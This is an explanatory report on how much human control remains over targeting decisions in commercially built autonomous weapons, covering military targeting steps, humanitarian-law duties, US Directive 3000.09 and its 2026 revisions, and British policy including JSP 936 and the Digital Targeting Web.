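# Human control over targeting decisions in commercial autonomous weapons systems

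## How a targeting decision is made and where people take part

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Selecting a target means choosing a particular object, person or group to attack, and engaging it means using force against it. Militaries have had such weapons for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980, searches for incoming missiles, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has destroyed them, with no operator input during this sequence. More than twenty other countries have since adopted it, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026).

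A gun like that defends a ship against targets that are almost never civilian. Newer products are used in places where civilians are more likely to be present. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, estimates that drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, where software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is already routine.

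Several kinds of company sell autonomous weapons systems. Venture-backed firms such as Anduril, in the United States, build drones and the software that runs them. Established arms makers like Lockheed Martin and Rheinmetall compete for the same budgets. State-owned exporters entered the market early, and Israel Aerospace Industries has had a drone that hunts radar emitters since the 1990s. The war in Ukraine has produced start-ups that sell drones and guidance kits to units at the front. General AI companies are also involved, sometimes uneasily. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, fell out with the Pentagon partly over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats the dispute as a sign of how unsettled the vocabulary is.

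How much a person still decides depends on which steps of an attack the software has taken over.

### The steps of an attack

US planners divide a fast-moving attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US joint targeting manual, gives the fullest public account of these steps.

A targeting decision begins when sensors search an area and detect something that might be worth attacking. Analysts know little about it at this point, and they may drop it, keep watching it or put it on a no-strike list. Software now does much of this work, searching video and radar returns for shapes that a tired analyst would miss.

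The crew next classifies the object, using sensors to establish what it is and exactly where it is. The aim of this step, known as the fix, is "positive identification", which NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, ties to reasonable certainty that the object is a valid military objective. A camera cannot provide that certainty. Image software can recognise a pickup truck, but that does not establish whether the truck is carrying fighters or a family. After the fix, the crew tracks the object, usually with software holding the lock. If the track breaks, the crew has to fix the object again and may have to find it again too.

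People are most involved in the step the manual calls "target". Staff officers check the proposed target against the commander's aims, the law of war, the lists of protected sites and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon, and submit the case to someone with the authority to approve it. Legal advisers give their opinion, but the commander is responsible for the result. The software used in this step is a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not fire weapons.

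The order then goes out, and the crew has to receive and understand it. *JP 3-60* calls for identification to continue throughout the engagement, so that the attack can be aborted if something changes that would affect the decision. Afterwards someone looks at the target, often through another drone, and makes a first estimate of the damage. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorise a second attempt.

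In a planned attack, staff can work through these steps slowly. Against a fleeting target the steps overlap, and *JP 3-60* accepts that approval becomes "much abbreviated" when one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, as a strike drone does. CSIS counts only three to six people in the crew of one piloted drone in Ukraine, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload, someone who watches the sensor feeds and a commander who makes the decision.

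Sari concludes from the doctrine that target selection gradually narrows a pool of candidates, and that the software aboard a drone handles only a late part of this process, matching sensor data against a description that people wrote earlier. A person may therefore have selected the category of target but not the particular vehicle that is destroyed. Anyone who reads in a company's brochure that "a human selects the target" should check which of the two the company means.

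The division of labour between people and AI in American targeting may be shifting. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting manual, which it has not published. Bloomberg reporters saw the manual. Their report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes an expected move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

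### What the law asks of an attacker

Judging whether an attack is lawful involves three duties under international humanitarian law, the law that governs how wars are fought. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives. The attacker may not target civilians, unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, or soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. An object counts as military when it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time, so a civilian van that an army has borrowed to carry troops to the front is a lawful target only while it is used that way. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to do everything feasible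 to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians where possible, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is wrong or the harm would be excessive. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), leaves all of these judgments to people. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but a human must determine whether the attack is lawful and remains accountable for that decision.

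### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and the loop

American policy distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The distinction depends on who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the weapon is.

The ICRC uses nearly the same definition but adds how the attack is triggered. After a person activates the weapon, it attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, the pattern of shape, heat or radar emission that the weapon treats as a target. The user therefore doesn't choose, and probably won't know, which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when or where. The definition doesn't require AI, and it includes landmines. It excludes software that only navigates or that locks on to a target someone has already chosen. It also excludes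 decision-support systems, as long as a person makes the decision.

That last exclusion has its critics. CSIS argues that the actual choice of target is increasingly made in the software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets, which a definition limited to the flying object leaves out. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would rather specify autonomy function by function. They are much less worried by software that tracks a target after a person has identified it than by software that finds the target and then hands the tracking to a person. Their approach is probably more practical for judging commercial products, since one drone may be autonomous in one function and fully manual in another.

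Most public debate uses the looser terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Just Security matches in-the-loop weapons roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and on-the-loop weapons to its operator-supervised autonomous category. Companies use the terms less carefully. Anduril has marketed a drone as having an operator "on the loop", but in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator who makes the final call on every target.

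Even used carefully, the phrases leave open how much control the person has. A person with a veto needs time to use it, and someone supervising a missile-defence gun has only seconds. The ICRC thinks that when a weapon works too fast for anyone to intervene, the duty of precaution may require the attacker to use a different one, if that is feasible. The person also needs enough information, and a live view of a target and the street around it supports judgments that an icon on a map does not. NATO allows commanders to delegate the power to approve an engagement, taking into account the type of target and the risk to civilians. An operator who lacks that power, or who has orders to approve every target that appears on the screen, has little control over the decision. Human control during an attack also depends on a working radio link, which jamming, hills, distance or the curve of the Earth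 can cut.

The American standard for autonomous weapons is "appropriate levels of human judgment", while many states and campaigners want the stricter "meaningful human control". Neither phrase has an agreed definition. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argued that a definition of meaningful human control should start from how militaries actually choose targets.

### One drone, used four ways

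A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area and attacks by flying into its target. In this invented but ordinary example, the drone has a camera, a radio link, a warhead, forty minutes of battery and software that can recognise vehicles, and it flies at 30 metres a second. Its crew wants to hit a rocket launcher that an enemy unit has been moving along a road near a village.

When the pilot flies the drone by hand all the way to the target, the commander watches the same video and approves a strike on a particular launcher on a particular stretch of road. The pilot keeps watching until the video cuts out. If a family car pulls alongside the launcher a few seconds before impact, the pilot may still be able to turn the drone away. The crew's information is specific and current, but limited to what a small camera shows. The weak point is the radio link. If jamming or a low hill cuts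 it during the dive, nobody controls the drone, which will usually fall or drift off course.

The industry addresses this with terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to its target. The pilot finds the launcher and marks it on the screen from 1,500 metres away, and the software flies the remaining 50 seconds, with or without a link. Because a person has still chosen this particular launcher, the weapon is semi-autonomous in American terms, and the ICRC would not call it an autonomous weapon either. But if the link drops straight after the marking, the crew's information is 50 seconds old at impact. If a car pulls up alongside the launcher in that time, the drone does not change course, and if the tracker slips from the launcher to a lorry parked next to it, nobody sees the error. If the link holds, the pilot can watch and call off the attack, provided the manufacturer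 built in a way to do so.

The crew could also let the drone search for targets. It circles until the software flags a shape as a launcher, then sends the operator a picture and a prompt, and it attacks only if the operator approves. This puts a human in the loop on any definition, because the operator decides about a specific object before the attack. How well the operator can judge the target depends on the information and time available. An operator with live video, a map and a minute to look around is doing roughly what the pilot did. If the same operator gets a cropped still, a label and ten seconds, while six other drones are also sending prompts, they mostly have just the software's classification to go on. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. After approval, the drone still has to fly to the target, and the situation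 on the road can change in that time, just as it can after a pilot marks a target by hand.

Finally, the operator can describe a target and leave the choice of vehicle to the software. They load a profile of the launcher's outline and heat pattern, mark a five-kilometre-square area on the map and set a thirty-minute window. The drone then attacks the first object it finds there that matches the profile. The operator has chosen a type of object, a place and a period, using the intelligence available at the time. They don't know which vehicle the drone will hit or who will be standing beside it, and they may have made their last decision half an hour before the warhead explodes. This is an autonomous weapon under both the American and ICRC definitions. If the operator also has a video feed and a stop button, they are "on the loop" as long as the feed isn't jammed.

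Lawyers disagree about whether an operator who uses the drone this way can meet the duty to verify the target. The ICRC holds that, when activating the weapon, the user must judge every strike it could make, anywhere in the box and at any time in the window, whatever might trigger it. This test is very hard to meet, which is one reason the ICRC wants states to confine such weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, in places without civilians, and to ban their use against people. It gives the example of a weapon that looks for the utility trucks enemy soldiers drive and finds similar trucks full of people fleeing.

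Sari thinks the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object under attack, so nobody can fully discharge it before the system has found that object, and some verification has to happen after activation. Others emphasize the decision to launch. Roorda (2015), in *NATO’s Targeting Process*, concluded that weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input may be lawful in many situations, if the state follows steps like NATO's and people decide when and how to use them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) accepts that distinction limits where and when such weapons may operate, but finds that it does not justify a blanket ban. However, Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* maintains that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control during use.

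How strong the case is for treating the launch as the targeting decision depends on where the weapon searches, for how long, and with what target profile. The case is fairly strong for a ten-minute search over open desert with a profile that matches no civilian vehicle, because the operator can get little wrong, but it looks much weaker for a half-hour search over a village road.

The distinction between attacking a chosen target and searching for a matching one can also become unclear during a single flight. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. Such a formation would seem to be a "specific target group", which would make the drones semi-autonomous at launch. By the time they arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the software then searches for the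 tanks one at a time, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group that a person chose. As of July 2026, the Pentagon had not specified how cohesive such a group must be.

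## What United States policy requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The current edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. It binds the armed services and the Pentagon's agencies. It affects companies indirectly, because the services may support only weapons that meet its standards. When an American firm sells such weapons to a foreign army, the government applies its existing rules on technology security.

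The directive doesn't apply to unarmed drones, cyber tools, landmines, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion seems to cover most decision-support software, even software that recommends targets, such as the Pentagon's Maven system. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, points out that the directive also doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones, or to police and border agencies.

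A weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which targets to attack, even if its software finds, tracks and identifies possible targets, alerts the operator to them, chooses when to fire and guides the weapon in. Missiles that lock on to a target only after launch can also qualify, but their crews must use tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the targets they selected. The classification therefore depends partly on how crews use the missile.

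An operator may also select a "specific target group", a phrase that the 2012 edition did not define. Under the 2023 definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain model is therefore using an autonomous weapon. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary, Scharre (2023) calls this the most significant clarification in the new edition. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 edition.

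### Judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must allow its commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The rule doesn't require a human in the loop, although officials, think tanks and news reports often interpret it that way. The phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the directive. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the text, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the omission was intentional. The directive also doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. The American commitment to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons comes from a separate document, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

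The belief probably persists because it is close to the truth for most weapons in service. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, uses "human in the loop" as a synonym for "semi-autonomous". Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review required for most autonomous weapons. A military service that wants quick approval therefore has a reason to leave target selection to an operator, although no rule requires this.

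The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment, in the directive's sense, means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It doesn't require anyone to steer the weapon. In a 2018 paper, the US government described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

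Horowitz shows that the standard can cover weapons with very different degrees of human control. On a ship with a Phalanx gun, a commander authorises the gun's use, and an operator switches it to automatic mode when more missiles are coming in than a person could handle. With a future air-to-air missile that recognises its own target, the human judgment lies in the commander's authorisation and the operator's decision to launch, and nobody can call the missile back. A commander might one day send an uncrewed aircraft to attack enemy bombers and fire at each one it identifies. The human judgment would then be the commander's decision to send it.

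This variety is the best argument for flexible wording. A rule strict enough for a drone over a town might stop a ship's crew from defending itself against a missile salvo. Horowitz also argues that "meaningful human control", which American officials have consistently opposed, implies closer supervision than many existing precision-guided weapons receive. Requiring live oversight would rule out weapons meant for places where the enemy jams radio links, and the Pentagon expects to lose reliable communications in a Pacific war.

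Human Rights Watch objects that neither edition of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who determines it. The objection about who decides is only partly fair, because three senior officials must do so for every weapon that goes through the full review, though the directive gives them no standard to apply. Human Rights Watch also criticises the 2023 edition for deleting several references to "control". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that removing it was "cleaner". The group would prefer a ban on weapons that select targets without meaningful human control and on autonomous weapons that target people, both of which the directive allows, subject to review.

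Horowitz's case is strongest at sea and in the air, where warships and bombers are hard to mistake for anything else. Horowitz concedes that an autonomous tank would be much harder to justify, because it would meet a wide variety of targets and circumstances. A commander could authorise a mission on a village road while knowing almost nothing about what the weapon would hit. The words "appropriate levels" would not clearly forbid this, so any real limit has to come from the testing and review rules.

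### Testing and lost communications

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic tests against an adversary who adapts and tries to defeat it. The tests should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected and completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The 2012 edition limited only the time. Scharre takes the new geographic limit to mean that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that roams without bounds, although the directive doesn't set a maximum time or area.

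The controls must show trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform, report the system's status, and provide a clear way to switch functions on and off. The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Yet Horowitz considers a missile that nobody can stop after launch compatible with the policy. Only the definition of operator-supervised weapons includes a working way for operators to stop the weapon.

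These duties apply no matter how the Pentagon buys the weapon, which matters for commercial drones because the military services often buy them through faster channels than they use for fighter jets. After a software change, testers must check that the critical safety features still work. For weapons that use AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software using new data.

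The directive doesn't give a maximum error rate. It assigns an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. The older edition required measures to "ensure" a weapon worked properly. The current one requires "sufficient confidence", which both Scharre and Human Rights Watch regard as weaker. The new wording may also be more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how software will behave in combat, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is enough. The duty to monitor systems after deployment may also be weaker in practice than on paper. In an October 2026 audit of ten military AI projects, three officials didn't know whether their projects would be monitored, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines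 for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

The tests are meant to prevent unintended engagements, which the 2023 edition defines as force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Human Rights Watch also fears that this definition leaves out harm to civilians near a legitimate target, but that reading seems too pessimistic given the mention of collateral damage.

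The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) instructed designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that, if the weapons lost contact, they would not select and attack targets that no authorised operator had chosen. The 2023 edition drops that instruction and mentions degraded communications only in a list of possible causes of failure.

Removing the rule probably has a modest practical effect. Under the old edition, a weapon that broke the rule needed senior approval. Under the new one, a drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link drops also needs senior approval, because it has an autonomous mode. A drone that continues towards the target its pilot marked is semi-autonomous under both editions. Still, the old rule was a clear requirement that engineers could build to and testers could check. Its removal is also hard to explain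 as an editorial change, because jamming is so common in current wars.

### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree to development. The same officials must agree to fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Formal development starts only after an early design review, so companies and laboratories can experiment with autonomous weapons and build prototypes without this approval.

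At the development stage, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps the weapon within limits of time and place, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for evidence that operators have the training and controls to exercise that judgment. By then lawyers must have completed a full legal review, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings or use that could make it fail.

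The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this process:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the services intend them to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects
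- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment

The 2023 edition broadened the defensive exemptions. The older edition covered only weapons located with the people they protected, so that someone could physically shut down a gun that malfunctioned. The exemptions now also cover weapons elsewhere on the network and weapons that guard uncrewed boats. Scharre notes that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks. The exemptions still don't cover autonomous weapons that target people.

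In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review, which Scharre calls an "escape clause". The 2012 wording suggested that the three approving officials had to request a waiver together, but now any one of four officials can request one. The 2012 edition also stated that a waiver could not remove the legal review, and the current edition omits this exception. However, the waiver covers only the approval requirements. Other parts of the directive set out the services' general duties to test their weapons and conduct legal reviews, so on a plain reading those duties still apply.

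### How the rules apply to a drone with two modes

The directive includes a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. For the loitering munition searching for a rocket launcher near a village, the results differ considerably depending on how the crew will use it.

In one mode, the software flags a possible launcher and the drone attacks only after the operator approves. The first step in the flowchart is to check whether an earlier approval already covers the weapon, or whether the services intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. The drone meets the second condition here because the operator selects each target. It can enter the ordinary acquisition process without senior approval, and officials should document why that approval wasn't needed. It still has to pass its tests and a legal review. The flowchart gives the same result whether the operator gets a minute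 of live video or ten seconds with a cropped still.

In the other mode, the drone searches an area and attacks the first object that matches the launcher's profile. A type of launcher isn't a specific target group, so the drone is an autonomous weapon in this mode. The defensive exemption doesn't apply, even if destroying launchers would protect a nearby base, because it covers intercepting attacks and this drone searches for targets. The other exemptions don't apply either, because the drone doesn't guard an uncrewed vehicle and it carries a warhead. It therefore needs the full senior review, and if the officials refuse approval, the services may not develop or field it.

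A drone that offers both modes also needs the review. But the flowchart depends on how the services intend to use the weapon, and a commercial drone may have functions its buyer doesn't plan to use. If the army bought this one only for strikes that an operator approves, it could probably treat the drone as semi-autonomous. Commanders could not then use the search mode without senior approval, and a software update that added such a mode would count as a modification needing review. Both safeguards work only if somebody notices that a change in settings or code has moved the weapon into another category.

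Commercial products may also miss the earlier of the two reviews. The directive calls for both reviews when the Pentagon develops a weapon and then fields it. If a company has already developed a drone with its own money, the officials may first see it just before troops receive it, when changing the design would be expensive.

### What is known about the reviews

Very little is public about how the Pentagon has used this process. In 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Human Rights Watch reports that when campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official told them he couldn't comment on individual weapons. That October, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through the process or would do so. According to the Congressional Research Service,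 senior officials had not publicly confirmed as of March 2026 whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

The 2019 statement may mean that the services had no weapon that needed review. They may also have avoided building such weapons, since Horowitz recalls that many people inside the Pentagon believed the directive banned them. Scharre adds that the original edition didn't explain how to start a review or whom to ask. The 2023 edition names an office to receive requests and creates a working group to advise on them, so the 2019 figure is a poor guide to what has happened since.

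Congress has passed laws that give it more information than the public gets. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and a later one requires an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defence act for fiscal 2026 added a rule on waivers, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* reproduces. Within 30 days of issuing a waiver, the secretary of defence must give the committees the reason for it, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The rule also covers any directive that replaces 3000.09.

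None of these laws requires the Pentagon to publish anything. A company that advertises a drone as compliant with Directive 3000.09 could mean that senior officials approved it or that it never needed their approval, and outsiders usually cannot find out which.

### The changes of 2026

The revised targeting manual of April 2026 predicts that AI will initiate actions while people monitor it, and warns that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Both ideas come from a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they are better read as a forecast than as permission to field such systems. The manual also cautions against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them, according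 to the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in June.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement describes current practice and goes further than the directive does. Horowitz distinguishes between a human who authorises an operation and one who approves each shot, and the Pentagon could have meant either. If it meant the second, a Phalanx in automatic mode is an exception, unless the Pentagon doesn't count the gun's software as AI.

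On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also sets terms for AI suppliers, gave the secretary of defence 90 days to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. The new text must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable and controllable. The memorandum uses "controllability" to mean being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which is close to the idea of a human on the loop. It doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force, so it doesn't require the update to keep or remove the directive's central phrase.

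The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December 2026, the 2023 directive was still the latest public version. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or finished the revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting manual. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so even a published directive might not contain all the rules.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by the recommendations of decision-support software, and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether allies are briefed about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has staff dedicated to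 preventing civilian harm. He warned that an adversary could deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or allied troops, in the hope that the host country would then close its bases to American forces. One of the few defences against this is testing against an adaptive opponent, which takes time.

Meanwhile, Hegseth has been pushing for faster approvals. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, his 28 September memo on counter-drone weapons calls for legal reviews within ten days of lawyers receiving the necessary information. It allows interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, and it tells commanders to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. Those instructions are reasonable for troops under drone attack, but many counter-drone weapons probably fall under the directive's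 defensive exemptions, so the reviews Hegseth is shortening may be their main checks.

Two days later Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the development, purchase and use of autonomous systems closer together. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* describes "warfighting acquisition", in which operators work directly with entrepreneurs and spending decisions move closer to front-line units. The Pentagon wants to establish the command by 1 October 2027. The Army then ordered faster fielding of several systems by fiscal 2028, including autonomous combat vehicles. Some of these vehicles may only drive themselves, but one that also selected its own targets would be close to the case that Horowitz considers hardest to test.

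The president can create the command without new legislation, though its commander would need Senate confirmation. Congress may need to act to grant the special powers over budgets and purchasing that Hegseth wants. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* compares the plan with section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027, which would authorise a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational testing. Under the current directive, the Pentagon's separate test office judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the required standards. If the new command's testers took over that work, the organisation responsible for getting autonomous weapons to troops quickly would also decide whether they were ready.

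Only the Senate bill contained the provision, and its prospects looked doubtful in early December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for including the command in that year's defence act as tenuous. By early December, the project's leaders had issued an internal memo with near-term deadlines, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They planned to work with Congress during December on the powers they wanted and to have a candidate for commander ready by early January for the president to nominate.

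## What Britain, NATO, other states and the UN talks require

Britain's standard is closer to the American one than its wording suggests. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this standard either by supervising the weapon live or by setting the limits within which it operates, so nobody has to approve each attack. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship may need defences that detect a threat and open fire faster than a human could react.

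The British government also says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, but the value of this assurance depends on the definition. The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2024) defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that operates without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. A weapon that complies with British policy therefore cannot be fully autonomous, however much it does by itself. The loitering munition that searches for a rocket launcher by itself is an autonomous weapon in American terms, but it might be acceptable under British policy because a person chose the target profile, the area and the period. Officials would decide case by case whether those limits were tight enough.

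The 2024 submission adds that human involvement must result in "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners favour and American officials oppose. Britain uses the phrase more loosely than most campaigners do. How and when people are involved depends on the weapon's purpose, its surroundings, the likely threats and the risk that the software does not work as intended. Much of the involvement can come long before a battle, when people write the specification, test the weapon and train its crew. The government denies that this shifts accountability to the manufacturer. Developers must build weapons that users can rely on, but operators and commanders are accountable for what the weapons do once deployed.

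### Joint Service Publication 936

The detailed rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. It is a directive to the ministry's staff and covers every kind of AI, from personnel software to weapons. Unlike the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, it clearly applies to decision-support systems, including software that recognises objects in surveillance footage or proposes a course of action.

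Some of its requirements would directly affect a commercial drone. For every agreed context of use, the project team must set out where humans are involved and who is accountable, and review both if the context changes. The team must also define the conditions in which the AI is meant to work and limit its behaviour, whether by place, time or function. If the system has several modes or levels of autonomy, the team must assess how each one affects people. This last duty is stricter than the American flowchart, which can exempt a drone from senior review if the army doesn't plan to use its search mode, whereas a British team would still have to assess that mode.

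JSP 936 contains no list of forbidden systems. Its premise is that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, and the ministry thinks it much more likely than not that a given concept could be delivered ethically. The publication also sets no minimum time for an operator to consider a target and no minimum amount of information for the operator to see. Where software gives advice, staff "should" identify other sources of information to understand how much the AI might influence the decision. The ministry uses "should" for recommendations and "must" for requirements.

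Who approves a project depends on its ethical risk rating. The ministry's second permanent secretary, who is one of its top civil servants, handles the most serious risks, or ministers do in exceptional cases. Defence-wide committees handle major risks, and individual services and commands handle smaller ones. Uses of AI in "kinetic effects", which include weapons, get special attention. Teams rate the risk that would remain if all the safeguards were in place and working as intended. If a team counts the operator's veto as a safeguard, the rating therefore assumes that the veto works. That assumption would be false if the operator approved nearly everything the software proposed, but the project might already have gone to a more junior official for approval.

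It is also hard to know how much of this happens in practice. The cover note calls the publication an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. A British system in service may therefore fall short of JSP 936 without anyone breaking the rules.

### The Digital Targeting Web and Asgard

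The Digital Targeting Web will put this policy under the most strain. The government announced it in May 2025 to connect sensors, the people or systems that decide, and weapons across all the armed services. According to *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper from the London defence institute RUSI, the government promised more than £1 billion in funding, a basic version in 2026 and delivery in 2027.

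Asgard is the army's part of this effort to find and strike targets faster. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that had won four-year contracts to develop its software. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* lists Anduril, the German firm Helsing, QinetiQ, Leonardo, Tekever, Oracle, BT, Faculty AI and Deloitte among them. The contract documents describe work on the "Decide" part of a cycle that the ministry calls sense, decide and effect. This is narrower than the article's description of the products as autonomous targeting systems. The software is supposed to support decisions and wouldn't fire anything itself, so most definitions of an autonomous weapon would exclude it, but JSP 936 would still apply.

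Whether the web meets the British standard will depend on which steps it automates. Software that only moves data between a radar and a headquarters raises few questions about human control. If software also approved strikes, and people stepped in only when something unusual happened, the ministry would have to show that limits set in advance gave meaningful human control. That arrangement would fit poorly with *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which makes human-machine teamwork the default and rejects the idea that more autonomous necessarily means more capable.

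RUSI's criticism is mostly about organisation. Its paper credits the project with strong foundations, but recommends that the ministry give the project's leaders more authority, publish the technical architecture and standards, and test the system at a realistic scale. Publishing the architecture would also help clarify human control, because it would show where a person's approval is required. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, an earlier RUSI study, recommends that European forces balance speed with legal and ethical safeguards.

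In May 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to remove the human "when required" because its adversaries would not hesitate to. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* presented this as a challenge to a rule that humans should always choose the targets. Carns insisted that his view was consistent with government policy. He seems to be right about the policy's wording, which since 2022 has allowed humans to exercise control through preset limits, a looser rule than "human in the loop" describes. He also pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

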